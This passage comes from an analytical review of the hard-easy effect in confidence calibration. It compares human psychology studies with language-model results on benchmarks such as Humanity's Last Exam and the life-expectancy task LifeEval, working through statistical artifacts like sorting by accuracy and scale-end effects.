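If all of it did, the hard-easy slope between high school biology and expert chemistry was between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the direction of the small error in biology. The same calculation for stated confidence gives 0.8 to 0.9. So in this model, token probabilities seem to have responded to difficulty more than stated confidence did, but still too little.

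First-token probabilities have their own weakness. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that tuned models often begin a reply with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly". The first token's probability then reflects the choice of opening word and gives little information about the answer.

### How written reasoning distorts the measurement

A chain of thought creates a larger problem, because the final letter nearly always matches the answer that the reasoning has reached. The model's uncertainty shows earlier in the text. Suppose a model working through a logic puzzle reaches a point where one inference leads to B and another to C. The token probabilities there may be close to even, but the model has to write one token, and every later token depends on that choice.

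In symbols, the chance that the model ends up answering C is an average over all the chains of thought r that it might write:

P(C | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(C | question, r)

The researcher reads only the last factor, for the one chain the model wrote. Suppose 60% of the possible chains conclude C and 40% conclude B, and the model then gives the matching letter a probability of 0.99. Over many attempts, the model would answer C about 60% of the time, but the token probability after any single attempt would still be 0.99.

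Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) measured this distortion in *Multiple Choice Questions* by giving seven chat models the MMLU questions twice, once asking for the letter alone and once asking for at least three steps of reasoning first. All seven gave their chosen option a higher average probability after reasoning.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which could justify some of the extra confidence. Fu and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, so its accuracy was identical. ECE still rose in all seven models, from 6 to 21 points in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7 to 9 in GPT-4o.

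The probability of the chosen option rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since right answers already had higher probabilities and less room to rise. The result also compares wrong answers with right ones rather than hard questions with easy ones, so it doesn't by itself show a hard-easy effect. The distortion doesn't always erase the difference between wrong and right answers, however. In one example, a wrong answer had a probability of 94% after coherent but mistaken reasoning, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning.

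Michael and colleagues also prompted models to reason first, and found that token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence for GPT-4o and the two Llama 3.1 models. The two measures had similar ECE, though stated confidence was slightly better calibrated in most cases. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities were multiples of 5%, while most of these models' stated confidences were.

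Higher values would add to GPT-4o's overconfidence on the LSAT puzzles but could remove its underconfidence on the SAT reading questions. Michael and colleagues give their token results for each test only as charts, so there are no exact values from which to calculate a slope.

If every token probability were 1, overconfidence would equal the share of wrong answers. The hard-easy slope would be 1, and underconfidence would be impossible. This result would not show whether the model had any information about difficulty before it settled on an answer.

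### Harder arithmetic problems

Results from Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) come close to this extreme. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, they tested five post-trained models, including two reasoning models, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and GSMHard, a version with larger numbers. The models wrote out their reasoning, and the researchers averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer.

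| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K ECE | GSMHard accuracy | GSMHard ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.4 | 16.6 | 35.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.5 | 21.8 | 25.8 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 65.0 | 30.4 | 32.0 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3 8B Thinking | 95.8 | 4.2 | 81.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 93.8 | 6.2 | 70.1 | 29.8 |

In every row, the ECE is within 5 points of the share of wrong answers, and the two figures are almost identical for both Qwen models. This would happen if the answer tokens nearly always had a probability close to 1. Treating the ECE as overconfidence gives slopes between 0.96 and 1.01. The models were far more overconfident on the harder problems, but these slopes mostly reflect when the researchers measured the token probabilities.

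Ma and colleagues also averaged the token probabilities over the whole response, which captures uncertainty during the reasoning. On GSM8K, the running average tended to rise during responses that ended in a right answer and fall during those that ended in a wrong one. The whole-response average had a lower ECE than the probabilities of the answer tokens for every model on both sets of problems.

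A lower ECE did not mean a lower slope. With the whole-response average, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE was 5.3 points on GSM8K and 45.7 on GSMHard. If all the calibration error on GSMHard was overconfidence, the slope was at least 0.85 for each of the five models. The whole-response average was lower than the probability of the answer tokens, but it barely fell when the problems became harder. It is also an odd measure of confidence, since many of the words it covers have little to do with whether the answer is right.

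A third method asked the model whether its finished answer was true or false and used the probability of "True" as the confidence score. Its ECE was also larger on GSMHard in all five models, rising from 9.7 to 33.3 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

Another experiment by Ma and colleagues shows the effect without relying on ECE alone. They used Llama 3.1 8B's results on GSMHard to fit a correction that converts answer-token probabilities into estimated accuracy. When they applied it to the same model's answers on GSM8K, the ECE rose by 19 or 21 points, depending on the method. Answers with the same token probability were much more likely to be right on GSM8K than on GSMHard, so the correction made the model's confidence on the easier problems far too low.

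## Can sorting questions by the model's own accuracy create the effect?

Sorting questions by the same results that are used to score the model's confidence can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The size of this artifact depends mainly on how many answers each accuracy figure is based on. It can be very large for single questions and very small for whole tests that differ widely in difficulty.

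### A calibrated model that looks miscalibrated

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question in a set correctly and always states 70% confidence. No question is harder for it than any other, and its confidence is exactly right. A researcher asks each question ten times and sorts the questions by how many answers were right. By luck alone, some questions get more than seven right answers and others fewer.

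| Right answers out of 10 | Share of questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 38% | 84.6% | 70% | −14.6 points |
| 7 | 27% | 70.0% | 70% | 0 |
| 6 or fewer | 35% | 54.0% | 70% | +16.0 points |

This looks like a hard-easy effect, but the model only did worse on the "hard" questions by chance. To check, the researcher can ask every question ten more times, keep the old labels, and compute accuracy from the new answers alone. Accuracy is then about 70% in both groups, and the gaps disappear.

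The check works only if the model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and always gets the same 700 right and the other 300 wrong. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, but because new answers repeat the old ones, it looks 70 points overconfident on the 300 questions and 30 points underconfident on the 700. A model running at temperature 0 behaves much like this. The researcher then has to sort larger groups of questions, such as school subjects, by accuracy, using some questions from each group for sorting and others for scoring.

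### The slope formula

Let A be the model's accuracy on a question or test and C its mean confidence. Overconfidence is C − A, and own-accuracy difficulty is 1 − A. A regression coefficient is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis, so

hard-easy slope = Cov(C − A, 1 − A) / Var(1 − A) = [Var(A) − Cov(C, A)] / Var(A) = 1 − b

Here b = Cov(C, A) / Var(A) is the slope from regressing confidence on accuracy, which is the number of points confidence rises for each one-point rise in accuracy. The effect appears whenever b is below 1.

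There are two ways for b to fall below 1. The model's confidence may respond too weakly to its true chance of being right, or the accuracy figures may contain luck, which even perfect confidence could not follow. To see how much luck alone contributes, suppose the model is calibrated, so that C equals its true chance p on each question. The slope is then

N / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true chances across questions and N is the variance that luck adds to the accuracy figures. With n answers per question, N is the average of p(1 − p), divided by n. If the true chances have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, then V is 0.04 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.7 − 0.7² − 0.04 = 0.17.

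| Answers per question | N | Slope of a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.0017 | 0.04 |

If the model answers each question only once, sorting by accuracy just separates right answers from wrong ones, the grouping already discussed for the GRACE trivia study. The calibrated model in this example averages 76% confidence on its right answers and 57% on its wrong ones, so it looks 24 points underconfident when right and 57 points overconfident when wrong.

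Scoring on a fresh batch brings the calibrated model's slope down to 0. It also makes a real effect look smaller, because luck still affects how the questions are sorted. With ten answers per question and the same spread of true chances, a model with a real slope of 0.5 would show a slope of about 0.35.

### The ends of the confidence scale

At 98% accuracy, a model can't be more than 2 points overconfident, because confidence can't exceed 100%. But on questions with two options, it could be 48 points underconfident, because its confidence in its choice can be as low as 50%. Below that, it should have chosen the other option. At 50% accuracy, it can be up to 50 points overconfident but can't be underconfident.

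Random errors in the stated numbers can then look like a bias. Suppose a model knows its true chance of being right on a two-option question but states a number that is 10 points too high or too low, equally often, and always between 50% and 100%.

- With a true chance of 50%, it states 50% or 60%. The average is 55%, which is 5 points too high.
- With a true chance of 75%, it states 65% or 85%. The average is 75%, which is exactly right.
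- With a true chance of 98%, it states 88% or 100%. The average is 94%, which is 4 points too low.

The slope between the hardest and easiest of these cases is about 0.19, even though the errors aren't biased in either direction. Psychologists call this a scale-end effect. Scoring new answers removes the effect of luck in the accuracy figures, but it doesn't remove this one, because the stated confidence really is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Noise and the edge of the scale cause this pattern, rather than a misjudgment of difficulty.

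### How much of the human effect survives correction

Juslin and colleagues argued in 2000 that psychologists had read too much into the hard-easy effect because they had overlooked such problems. They call the double use of accuracy "linear dependency". In their example, four tests each have a true accuracy of 75% and a mean confidence of 75%. Measurement error alone makes the observed accuracy 80% on two tests and 70% on the other two, so the correlation between observed accuracy and overconfidence is −1.

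Juslin and colleagues also discuss regression effects, which arise whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated. On topics where people's accuracy is unusually low, their confidence will therefore tend to be closer to average. Some of this comes from measurement error. The rest exists in the true values and would appear again if the study were repeated, so they regard it as a more genuine hard-easy effect. They still doubt that a bias in thinking explains it. If people are overconfident because they look only for evidence that supports their answer, it is hard to see why they would start looking for opposing evidence when a test becomes easy.

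Juslin and colleagues used 17 data sets from their own laboratory, all with two-option general-knowledge questions, to estimate what remains after correction. They regressed overconfidence on accuracy, so their slopes are negative. The table reverses the sign to match the hard-easy slope, and its margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Correction | Hard-easy slope | Share of variance explained |
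|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 ± 0.31 | 51% |
| Scale ends | 0.41 ± 0.31 | 31% |
| Double use of accuracy | 0.42 ± 0.27 | 23% |
| Both | 0.20 ± 0.27 | 6% |

To estimate the effect of the scale ends, they fitted a model of random error to almost 40,000 responses. The error had a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. In their model, this error alone produced a slope of 0.22, with 6 points of overconfidence at 50% accuracy and 6 points of underconfidence at 100%.

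To avoid measuring both difficulty and overconfidence from the same answers, they split each data set into two halves, measured accuracy on one half and overconfidence on the other, and then swapped the halves. They took this method from Klayman and colleagues (1999), who found no significant hard-easy effect across eight topics when they used it.

The final slope of 0.20 does not differ significantly from zero, but its confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.47 is consistent with anything from no effect to a substantial one. Juslin and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate when one correction is applied on top of another. Splitting the data also makes a real effect look somewhat smaller, as in the example above. The slope of 0.63 for untrained participants in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 experiment can't come from the double use of accuracy, because the researchers labeled the questions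 in advance. The ends of the scale may have contributed to that slope, though.

Juslin and colleagues also sorted data sets by mean confidence instead of accuracy and found no reliable relationship with overconfidence. They had expected a weaker relationship because mean confidence contains less random error than accuracy does. But this analysis tests calibration at each level of confidence, and the model in the earlier example, which always reports 70% confidence, would pass such a test even though its confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

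### Why almost any judge shows the effect

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), worked out exactly when the effect appears. It does so if and only if

corr(C, A) × SD(C) < SD(A)

Dividing both sides by SD(A) gives b < 1, the condition derived above. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the effect must appear whenever confidence varies less across tests than accuracy does.

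Someone who fills in confidence numbers without reading the questions will therefore show the effect, because their confidence has zero correlation with their accuracy. Even a person whose confidence on every question equals their true chance of answering it correctly will almost always show it. On any one test, this person gets a few more or a few fewer questions right by luck than those chances imply, and their confidence doesn't change to match.

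Merkle modeled a person who knows their true chance t of being correct on every question but adds random error with variance σ² when stating it. All the tests draw their questions from the same pool. The effect appears if σ² is smaller than the average of t(1 − t). That average is 0.167 if the true chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, while earlier estimates of the error variance in real people lie between 0.015 and 0.03. Merkle also simulated 353,495 combinations of error and test difficulty, using 1,000 tests of 50 questions for each. The effect was absent in only 146 combinations, all at the most extreme settings, where the simulated person was nearly certain about the questions.

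Merkle concludes that the presence of the effect says nothing about how good a person's confidence judgments are. This is right about its presence, but his condition concerns only the sign of the relationship and not the size of the gaps. His formulas also show why the slope alone can mislead. For a perfectly calibrated person with evenly spread chances, t has a variance of 0.021, and the slope is

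0.167 / (0.167 + 0.021) = 0.89

The slope is 0.89 whether the tests have 20 questions or 2,000, because test length cancels out. But the gaps shrink as the tests get longer. With 100 questions per test, overconfidence would typically differ from zero by about 4 points. A steep slope is therefore weak evidence if the tests barely differ in accuracy, and much stronger evidence if their accuracy differs by 50 points.

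### Questions chosen because they are tricky

Selecting difficult questions can also create overconfidence, even before anyone sorts the results. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, explain this with questions about which of two German cities has more inhabitants. A person may not know the populations but may know that only one of the cities has a team in the top soccer league. Among large West German cities at the time, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs, so someone who has learned this from experience can reasonably be about 91% confident.

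People who write quizzes like questions with surprising answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong. In a quiz full of such questions, clues that usually work fail more often than normal, so confidence that would normally be reasonable is too high.

They tested this idea on 80 German students, who answered two sets of questions. One set covered all 300 pairs of 25 cities drawn at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The other was an ordinary general-knowledge quiz with 50 questions. On the quiz, the students got 52.9% right with a mean confidence of 66.7%, so they were 13.8 points overconfident. On the city pairs, they got 71.7% right with a mean confidence of 70.8%, so the overconfidence disappeared.

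The researchers then picked 50 city questions that were as hard for the students as the quiz questions, and the students were overconfident again. The questions were still about cities, so choosing them by difficulty was enough to bring the overconfidence back. Luck explains little of this, because 80 students answered each question, so the standard error of each question's accuracy is at most 6 points. On most of these questions, the usual clues probably pointed to the wrong city.

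Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the quiz was harder than the city questions, so the overconfidence "could be entirely due to the difficulty effect" (quoted by Juslin and colleagues). In Griffin and Tversky's own study, people compared US states on three topics and were overconfident, with accuracies of 68%, 51% and 49%.

No one could separate the two explanations with only two sets of questions. Juslin and colleagues later collected 95 results from selected questions and 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined group, such as all the countries of the world. Mean confidence was 73% for both. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point, respectively.

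They then compared hard sets of selected and random questions with equal accuracy, about 65%. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 points on the random ones. Both sides therefore seem to have been partly right. Selection adds overconfidence beyond what difficulty predicts, but people are somewhat overconfident even on random questions when these are hard.

Gigerenzer and colleagues also deny that people are insensitive to difficulty. After each block of 50 questions, the students estimated how many they had got right. Their average estimate was about 25 on the quiz, where they scored about 26, and about 27 on the city questions, where they scored about 36. In this experiment the estimates barely changed with difficulty, and they were accurate on the quiz because the scores there happened to be close to them. In a second experiment the estimates changed more, rising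 by about 12 percentage points while accuracy rose by about 18.

Their theory also predicts that the effect can reverse if the easier questions are tricky and the harder ones are not. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, in which people were more overconfident on general-knowledge questions than on predictions of basketball games, although the predictions were harder. Merkle replies that two tests are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

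### Benchmarks built from questions that models failed

Some AI benchmarks select for difficulty far more strictly than quiz writers do. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Its organizers first tested submitted questions on leading language models and rejected those that were too easy for the models. According to Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for the exam, reviewers then shortlisted the best questions, and organizers and experts made the final choice. They later removed questions whose answers were easy to find by searching.

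A filter like this can make a calibrated model look badly overconfident. The model in the earlier example answers 1,000 questions with 70% confidence in each and always gets the same 300 wrong. If the organizers keep only those 300, its accuracy on the new benchmark is 0% and its confidence is still 70%.

Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. Like ECE, it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but it gives large gaps more weight. In the paper that introduced the exam, most models had calibration errors above 70%. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results as of February 18, 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50%, Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% and 46%, and GPT-5 Pro had 31.6% and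 49%. Four models with accuracies between 4% and 9%, including Llama 4 Maverick, had calibration errors between 77% and 83%. Those errors must be mostly overconfidence, because a model that is almost always wrong has little room to be underconfident.

The filter applies most directly to the models whose failures the organizers used to choose the questions. Newer models may share some of those mistakes, but the organizers did not use the newer models' results. The filter also can't explain why models differ so much on the same questions. For example, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, 2025) reports clearly lower calibration errors for these two reasoning models than for earlier ones.

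Filtering also favors questions with a wrong official answer. A model that gives the true answer to such a question is marked wrong, so the question looks hard and stays in the set. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's team partly confirmed this. Every such error lowers measured accuracy and makes justified confidence look excessive. The exam therefore gives strong evidence that models state high confidence on questions they get wrong, but it can't show how their confidence changes as questions become harder.

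### The "Dunning-Kruger effect" in code models

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports a related pattern. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill in an area to overestimate their performance. The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, computed overconfidence for each language, and ordered the languages by each model's accuracy. Models were more overconfident in languages where they did poorly, such as COBOL and Prolog, than in Python and JavaScript. Weaker models were also more overconfident than stronger ones.

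Both comparisons use accuracy twice, so the formula applies, and the finding means that b was below 1. Luck probably explains little of it. Most languages had about 1,000 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points at 70% accuracy, and even Ceylon, which had the fewest questions (90), had a standard error of about 5 points. If true accuracy varied across languages with a standard deviation of 10 points, luck would give a calibrated model a slope of only about 0.02 with 1,000 questions per language and 0.2 with 90. The study does not establish whether the pattern has a purely statistical cause.

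The study's "relative confidence" measure has a more serious problem. The researchers showed the model pairs of questions, asked which one it was more confident of answering, and turned the choices into scores between 0 and 1, much like chess ratings. These scores rank the questions for one model but don't measure how likely the model is to be right. A weak model and a strong one that rank the questions in the same order get the same scores, so subtracting accuracy automatically makes the weak model look more overconfident. The study reports that the strongest models may be underconfident by this measure, but the scoring alone could produce that result.

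The study's correlations don't settle the question either. They relate accuracy to the difference between stated and relative confidence, not to overconfidence. The study also reports identical values for the comparison across 37 languages and the comparison across six models, down to the last digit of the p-values, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

### What the artifact cannot explain

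Random error in measured accuracy is far too small to explain the overconfidence on the LSAT logic puzzles in the study by Michael and colleagues. Five chat models were overconfident by 29 to 55 points, while the standard error of accuracy on 86 questions is about 5 points. Picking out the hardest test after seeing the results adds little to this error. If all six tests had 86 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest measured accuracy would on average be only about 6 points below 70%.

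The formula also shows that luck explains little of the slope. If a perfectly calibrated model had accuracies as far apart as GPT-4o's on the logic puzzles and the SAT reading questions, luck would give it a slope of about 0.01, compared with GPT-4o's 1.1.

The limits of the confidence scale don't explain the overconfidence either. On a question with five options, a model's confidence in its preferred option lies between 20% and 100%. Confidence values spread evenly over that range would average 60%, but all five models averaged more than that while getting about a third of the puzzles right.

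Juslin and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which looks for overconfidence at an accuracy above 75%. Luck and the ends of the confidence scale both produce underconfidence on easy questions, so overconfidence there is much harder to dismiss as an artifact. They found no study of people answering randomly drawn general-knowledge questions that met this standard. Language models come closer to meeting it. On the true-or-false questions of BoolQ, five of the six chat models had accuracies between 78% and 85%, and all five were overconfident, by about 8 to 14 points. BoolQ is not a random sample from a defined group of questions, so selection could still contribute to this result. The result also shows general overconfidence, not a response to difficulty.

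Statistical causes are more plausible for underconfidence on easy tests, where the gaps are smaller. Random error of the size Juslin and colleagues estimated in people produces about 6 points of underconfidence at the top of the scale. That matches the smallest underconfidence among the chat models on the SAT reading questions, but Claude Haiku 3 was underconfident by 20 points and DeepSeek-V3 by 22.

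## Does the effect remain when difficulty is set independently of the model?

The effect remains in LifeEval, the life-expectancy task by Michael and colleagues, where life tables determine the difficulty of each question before any model answers it. Its size differs greatly between models. Some hardly change their confidence as difficulty changes, while others adjust it almost fully. Evidence from ordinary test questions is weaker, because it is hard to tell how difficult a question is for a model without looking at that model's answers.

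### Five ways to set difficulty

The simplest way to set difficulty independently of the model is to use the school level each question was written for, as Xu and colleagues did. These labels don't depend on the tested model's answers, so luck in those answers can't create the rise in calibration error from one level to the next. But three levels make a coarse scale, and they describe what is hard for students. The expert questions also came from a different benchmark than the school and college questions, so the two sets may differ in more than difficulty.

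Human error rates give a finer scale, but people and models often find different questions hard. Bao and colleagues compared human difficulty labels with the share of eight language models that failed on each problem in two sets of competition mathematics problems, HARP and E2H-AMC. The rank correlation was 0.354 on HARP and 0.535 on E2H-AMC. Sorting by human difficulty would therefore put many problems in the wrong group for a model, which would make any hard-easy effect harder to see.

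The error rates of other models should be closer to what is hard for the tested model. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates difficulty this way with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a solver with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance of a correct answer is one half when the solver's ability equals the question's difficulty. Fitting this curve to the answers of many solvers gives estimates of each solver's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale.

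Models share much of their training data, however, and probably many of their mistakes. If a question misleads most models in the same way, their failures mark it as hard, and the tested model is likely to give the same wrong answer with high confidence. The problem of tricky questions, which Gigerenzer and colleagues studied using German cities, therefore remains even though luck plays no part. A question whose official answer is wrong causes the same problem.

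A researcher can also ask the tested model how hard each question is. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared such ratings with real results from a large reading and writing test. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.578 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and large errors count more than small ones. All the models had trouble identifying hard questions, and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were.

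In the economics exam of *Wrong and More Confident*, models' difficulty ratings correlated only weakly with their accuracy (−0.185). Models got 67% of the tasks right in the quarter they rated easiest, 68% in the next, 59% in the third and 38% in the quarter they rated hardest. Adding a red herring to a task lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, yet models rated the altered tasks 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale (p = 0.071).

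Sorting questions by the model's own difficulty ratings could hide part of the effect. A model that mistakes a hard question for an easy one will probably rate it as easy and state high confidence in a wrong answer, so the overconfidence counts toward the easy group.

The fifth method is to build the difficulty into the question. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which can fill in the tokens of a reply in any order, on arithmetic problems at four levels of difficulty, from simple addition to nested operations. The model's confidence, measured as the probability of the answer tokens, fell from about 0.99 at the easiest level to about 0.55 at the hardest. Whether it fell far enough depends on how often the model was right at each level.

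Researchers who construct easier and harder versions of a question often don't know how much harder one is than the other. Michael and colleagues make this objection to tests that vary the number of clues. They designed LifeEval so that they could calculate the difficulty of each question.

### How LifeEval works

The model receives an American's sex and current age, and a radius of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. It reasons briefly, guesses the age at which the person will die, and gives the probability that the guess is within that radius of the true age at death.

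Michael and colleagues calculate the true probability from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2022. For each age and sex, the table gives the probability of dying within a year and the number of people still alive out of 100,000 births. If the guess is k and the radius is r, the probability that the guess is close enough is

p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

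Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone of that age dies before the next birthday. Each product is the chance of dying at age i. Their sum is the number of people who die within the range divided by the number alive at the starting age.

The sample question that Michael and colleagues print concerns a man who has lived at least 25 years, with a radius of 5. Their sample reply guesses 78 and states a confidence of 35%. The guess covers deaths at ages 73 to 83. Of 100,000 males born, 97,963 are alive at 25, 64,379 at 73, and 35,557 at 84, so

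p = (64,379 − 35,557) / 97,963 = 29.4%

The reply is about 6 points overconfident.

Difficulty is 1 minus the probability for the best possible guess. For this man the best guess is 85, which covers ages 80 to 90:

(47,715 − 13,703) / 97,963 = 34.7%

The difficulty is therefore 65.3%. Men who reach 25 die at 76 on average, but the best guess is 85, because early deaths pull the average down while the most common ages at death are in the eighties.

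The same calculation for the other radii shows how much the difficulty changes when only one number in the question does.

| Radius | True probability for a guess of 78 | Best guess | Best achievable probability | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.1% | 85 | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| 5 years | 29.4% | 85 | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| 10 years | 54.7% | 83 | 58.8% | 41.2% |
| 20 years | 85.8% | 77 | 86.0% | 14.0% |

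The chance of guessing correctly also depends on the person's current age. For a man who is already 80, the best guess of his age at death has a 20.4% chance of being within 1 year, twice the chance for the man of 25. A guess of 90 is practically certain to be within 20 years.

### Confidence at each radius

Averaged over the eleven models, stated confidence was 34.2% at a radius of 1 year, where the true probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, it was 80.5%, where the true probability was 92.0%. The models were about 25 points overconfident on the hardest questions and 11.5 points underconfident on the easiest. Between these two radii, confidence rose by 46 points while the true probability rose by 82, which gives a hard-easy slope of 0.44.

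The sorting artifact can't arise here because it requires chance variation in measured accuracy. Michael and colleagues score each guess by its exact probability of being right, rather than by whether one particular man died at 78. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore have zero overconfidence on every question and a slope of 0. The researchers had planned to score each guess as right or wrong, and they report the change as a departure from their preregistration.

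Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose almost point for point with difficulty (a slope of 0.996), so its confidence must have stayed nearly constant. This assumes that its accuracy fell about as much as the best achievable accuracy, which seems reasonable, since its guesses scored 53.0% on average and the best possible guesses would have scored 56.8%.

Haiku 3's confidence averaged 79.8%. For the 25-year-old man and a guess of 78, a model that always states 80% is 72 points overconfident at 1 year and 6 points underconfident at 20 years. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053, so its confidence fell by about 9.5 points for each 10-point rise in difficulty.

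Sensible caution is a poor explanation for a slope near 1 on this task, because the radius is given in the question. Ignorance about life expectancy doesn't justify high confidence at 1 year either. Suppose a model knows only that a man of 25 will die at some age from 25 to 100 and treats all 76 ages as equally likely. A radius of 1 year covers three of those ages, so the model should state 3/76, or about 4%. At 20 years it should state 41/76, or about 54%. This model would be underconfident at both radii, so ignorance could explain the underconfidence on easy questions but not the high confidence on hard ones.

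### Other explanations for the LifeEval results

Part of the pattern could be a scale-end effect, which arises because stated confidence can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 14 points too high or too low equally often, the size of random error that Juslin and colleagues estimated in people. At a true probability of 9.6%, the model would state 23.6% half the time and 0% the other half, an average of 11.8%, which is about 2 points too high. At 92.0%, it would state 78% or 100%, an average of 89%, which is 3 points too low. The effect would explain a small part of the 25 points of overconfidence and perhaps a quarter of the underconfidence.

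The wording of the prompt is a more serious concern for the weakest results. The general instructions are to give "the probability that your answer is correct", and only the reply template and the question mention a range. A model that followed the general instructions too literally might report its confidence in its estimate as a whole and ignore the radius. It would still be failing to use the information in the question, but the cause might be a misreading of this prompt rather than a general insensitivity to difficulty. Because all the questions share the same format, the model could make the same mistake hundreds of times.

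The "true" probability also assumes that death rates stay at their 2022 levels for the rest of a person's life, because that is how the Social Security Administration calculates it. A model could reasonably guess a higher age, since medicine may improve. This could shift the best guess by a few years, but it would not make a young person's age at death predictable to within a year.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that LifeEval is an unusual task whose results may not apply elsewhere. Its questions depend on how widely ages at death vary, so no amount of skill could make the 1-year questions easy. But on a logic puzzle, a better solver can reach certainty. A model could be poor at judging the variation in ages at death and still notice when it is struggling with a puzzle, or the reverse.

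### Did the models already know the tables?

The life tables are public, so the models may have seen them in training. To check, Michael and colleagues first searched the reasoning in 8,261 LifeEval responses for words connected with the tables. The search flagged 75.6% of them, which was far too many because the words also appear in ordinary remarks about life expectancy. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each response showed knowledge of specific table values. It found no evidence of this in 50.7% of responses, weak evidence in 26.9% and strong evidence in 22.3%.

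The researchers repeated the analysis on the responses without evidence. The table compares each model's hard-easy slope before and after this restriction.

| Model | Responses with strong evidence | Responses kept, out of 751 | Slope, all responses | Slope, kept responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0% | 731 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 706 | 0.604 | 0.598 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.1% | 692 | 0.180 | 0.177 |
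| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.3% | 483 | 0.327 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 709 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.5% | 238 | 0.874 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% | 252 | 0.941 | 0.896 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.9% | 261 | 0.192 | 0.238 |
| GPT-o3 | 50.1% | 36 | 0.189 | 0.412 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 45 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0% | 35 | 0.092 | 0.080 |

The effect remained, and the slopes barely changed for most of the models with several hundred responses left. GPT-o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had only 35 to 45 responses left, too few for a reliable slope. Those responses also came from harder questions than average, since the three models averaged 42% to 47% on them, compared with about 54% on the full set.

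The check is limited because Claude Sonnet 4 judged its own responses along with those of the other ten tested models. It also saw only the written reasoning, and a model can use a number without stating where it came from.

Still, knowledge of the tables should make a model's confidence more accurate and so reduce the effect. This knowledge might help explain why DeepSeek-R1's slope was so small, but it can't explain why Claude Haiku 3's was so large. A small slope doesn't require it either, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a slope of 0.18 with strong evidence of such knowledge in only one response.

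### Signs of difficulty in a model's behavior

A model's confidence can respond to difficulty only if the model has information about difficulty. Bao and colleagues tested whether models have this information, using the HARP and E2H-AMC problems and eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they measured a problem's difficulty by the error rate of the other seven models on that problem.

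The rankings depend somewhat on which models are used. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the two groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.519 on HARP and 0.849 on E2H-AMC. Across all 35 possible splits, the median correlation was 0.463 on HARP and 0.818 on E2H-AMC. By the usual correction for measurement error, even a perfect measure of difficulty would correlate with these labels at only about 0.78 on HARP and 0.94 on E2H-AMC.

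They compared these labels with several features of a model's behavior:

- Answer instability measures how often the answer changes when the wording does. The model answers seven versions of the problem with the same meaning, such as a rewording, an outline or a Chinese translation. The measure is the share of the 21 possible pairs of answers that don't match.
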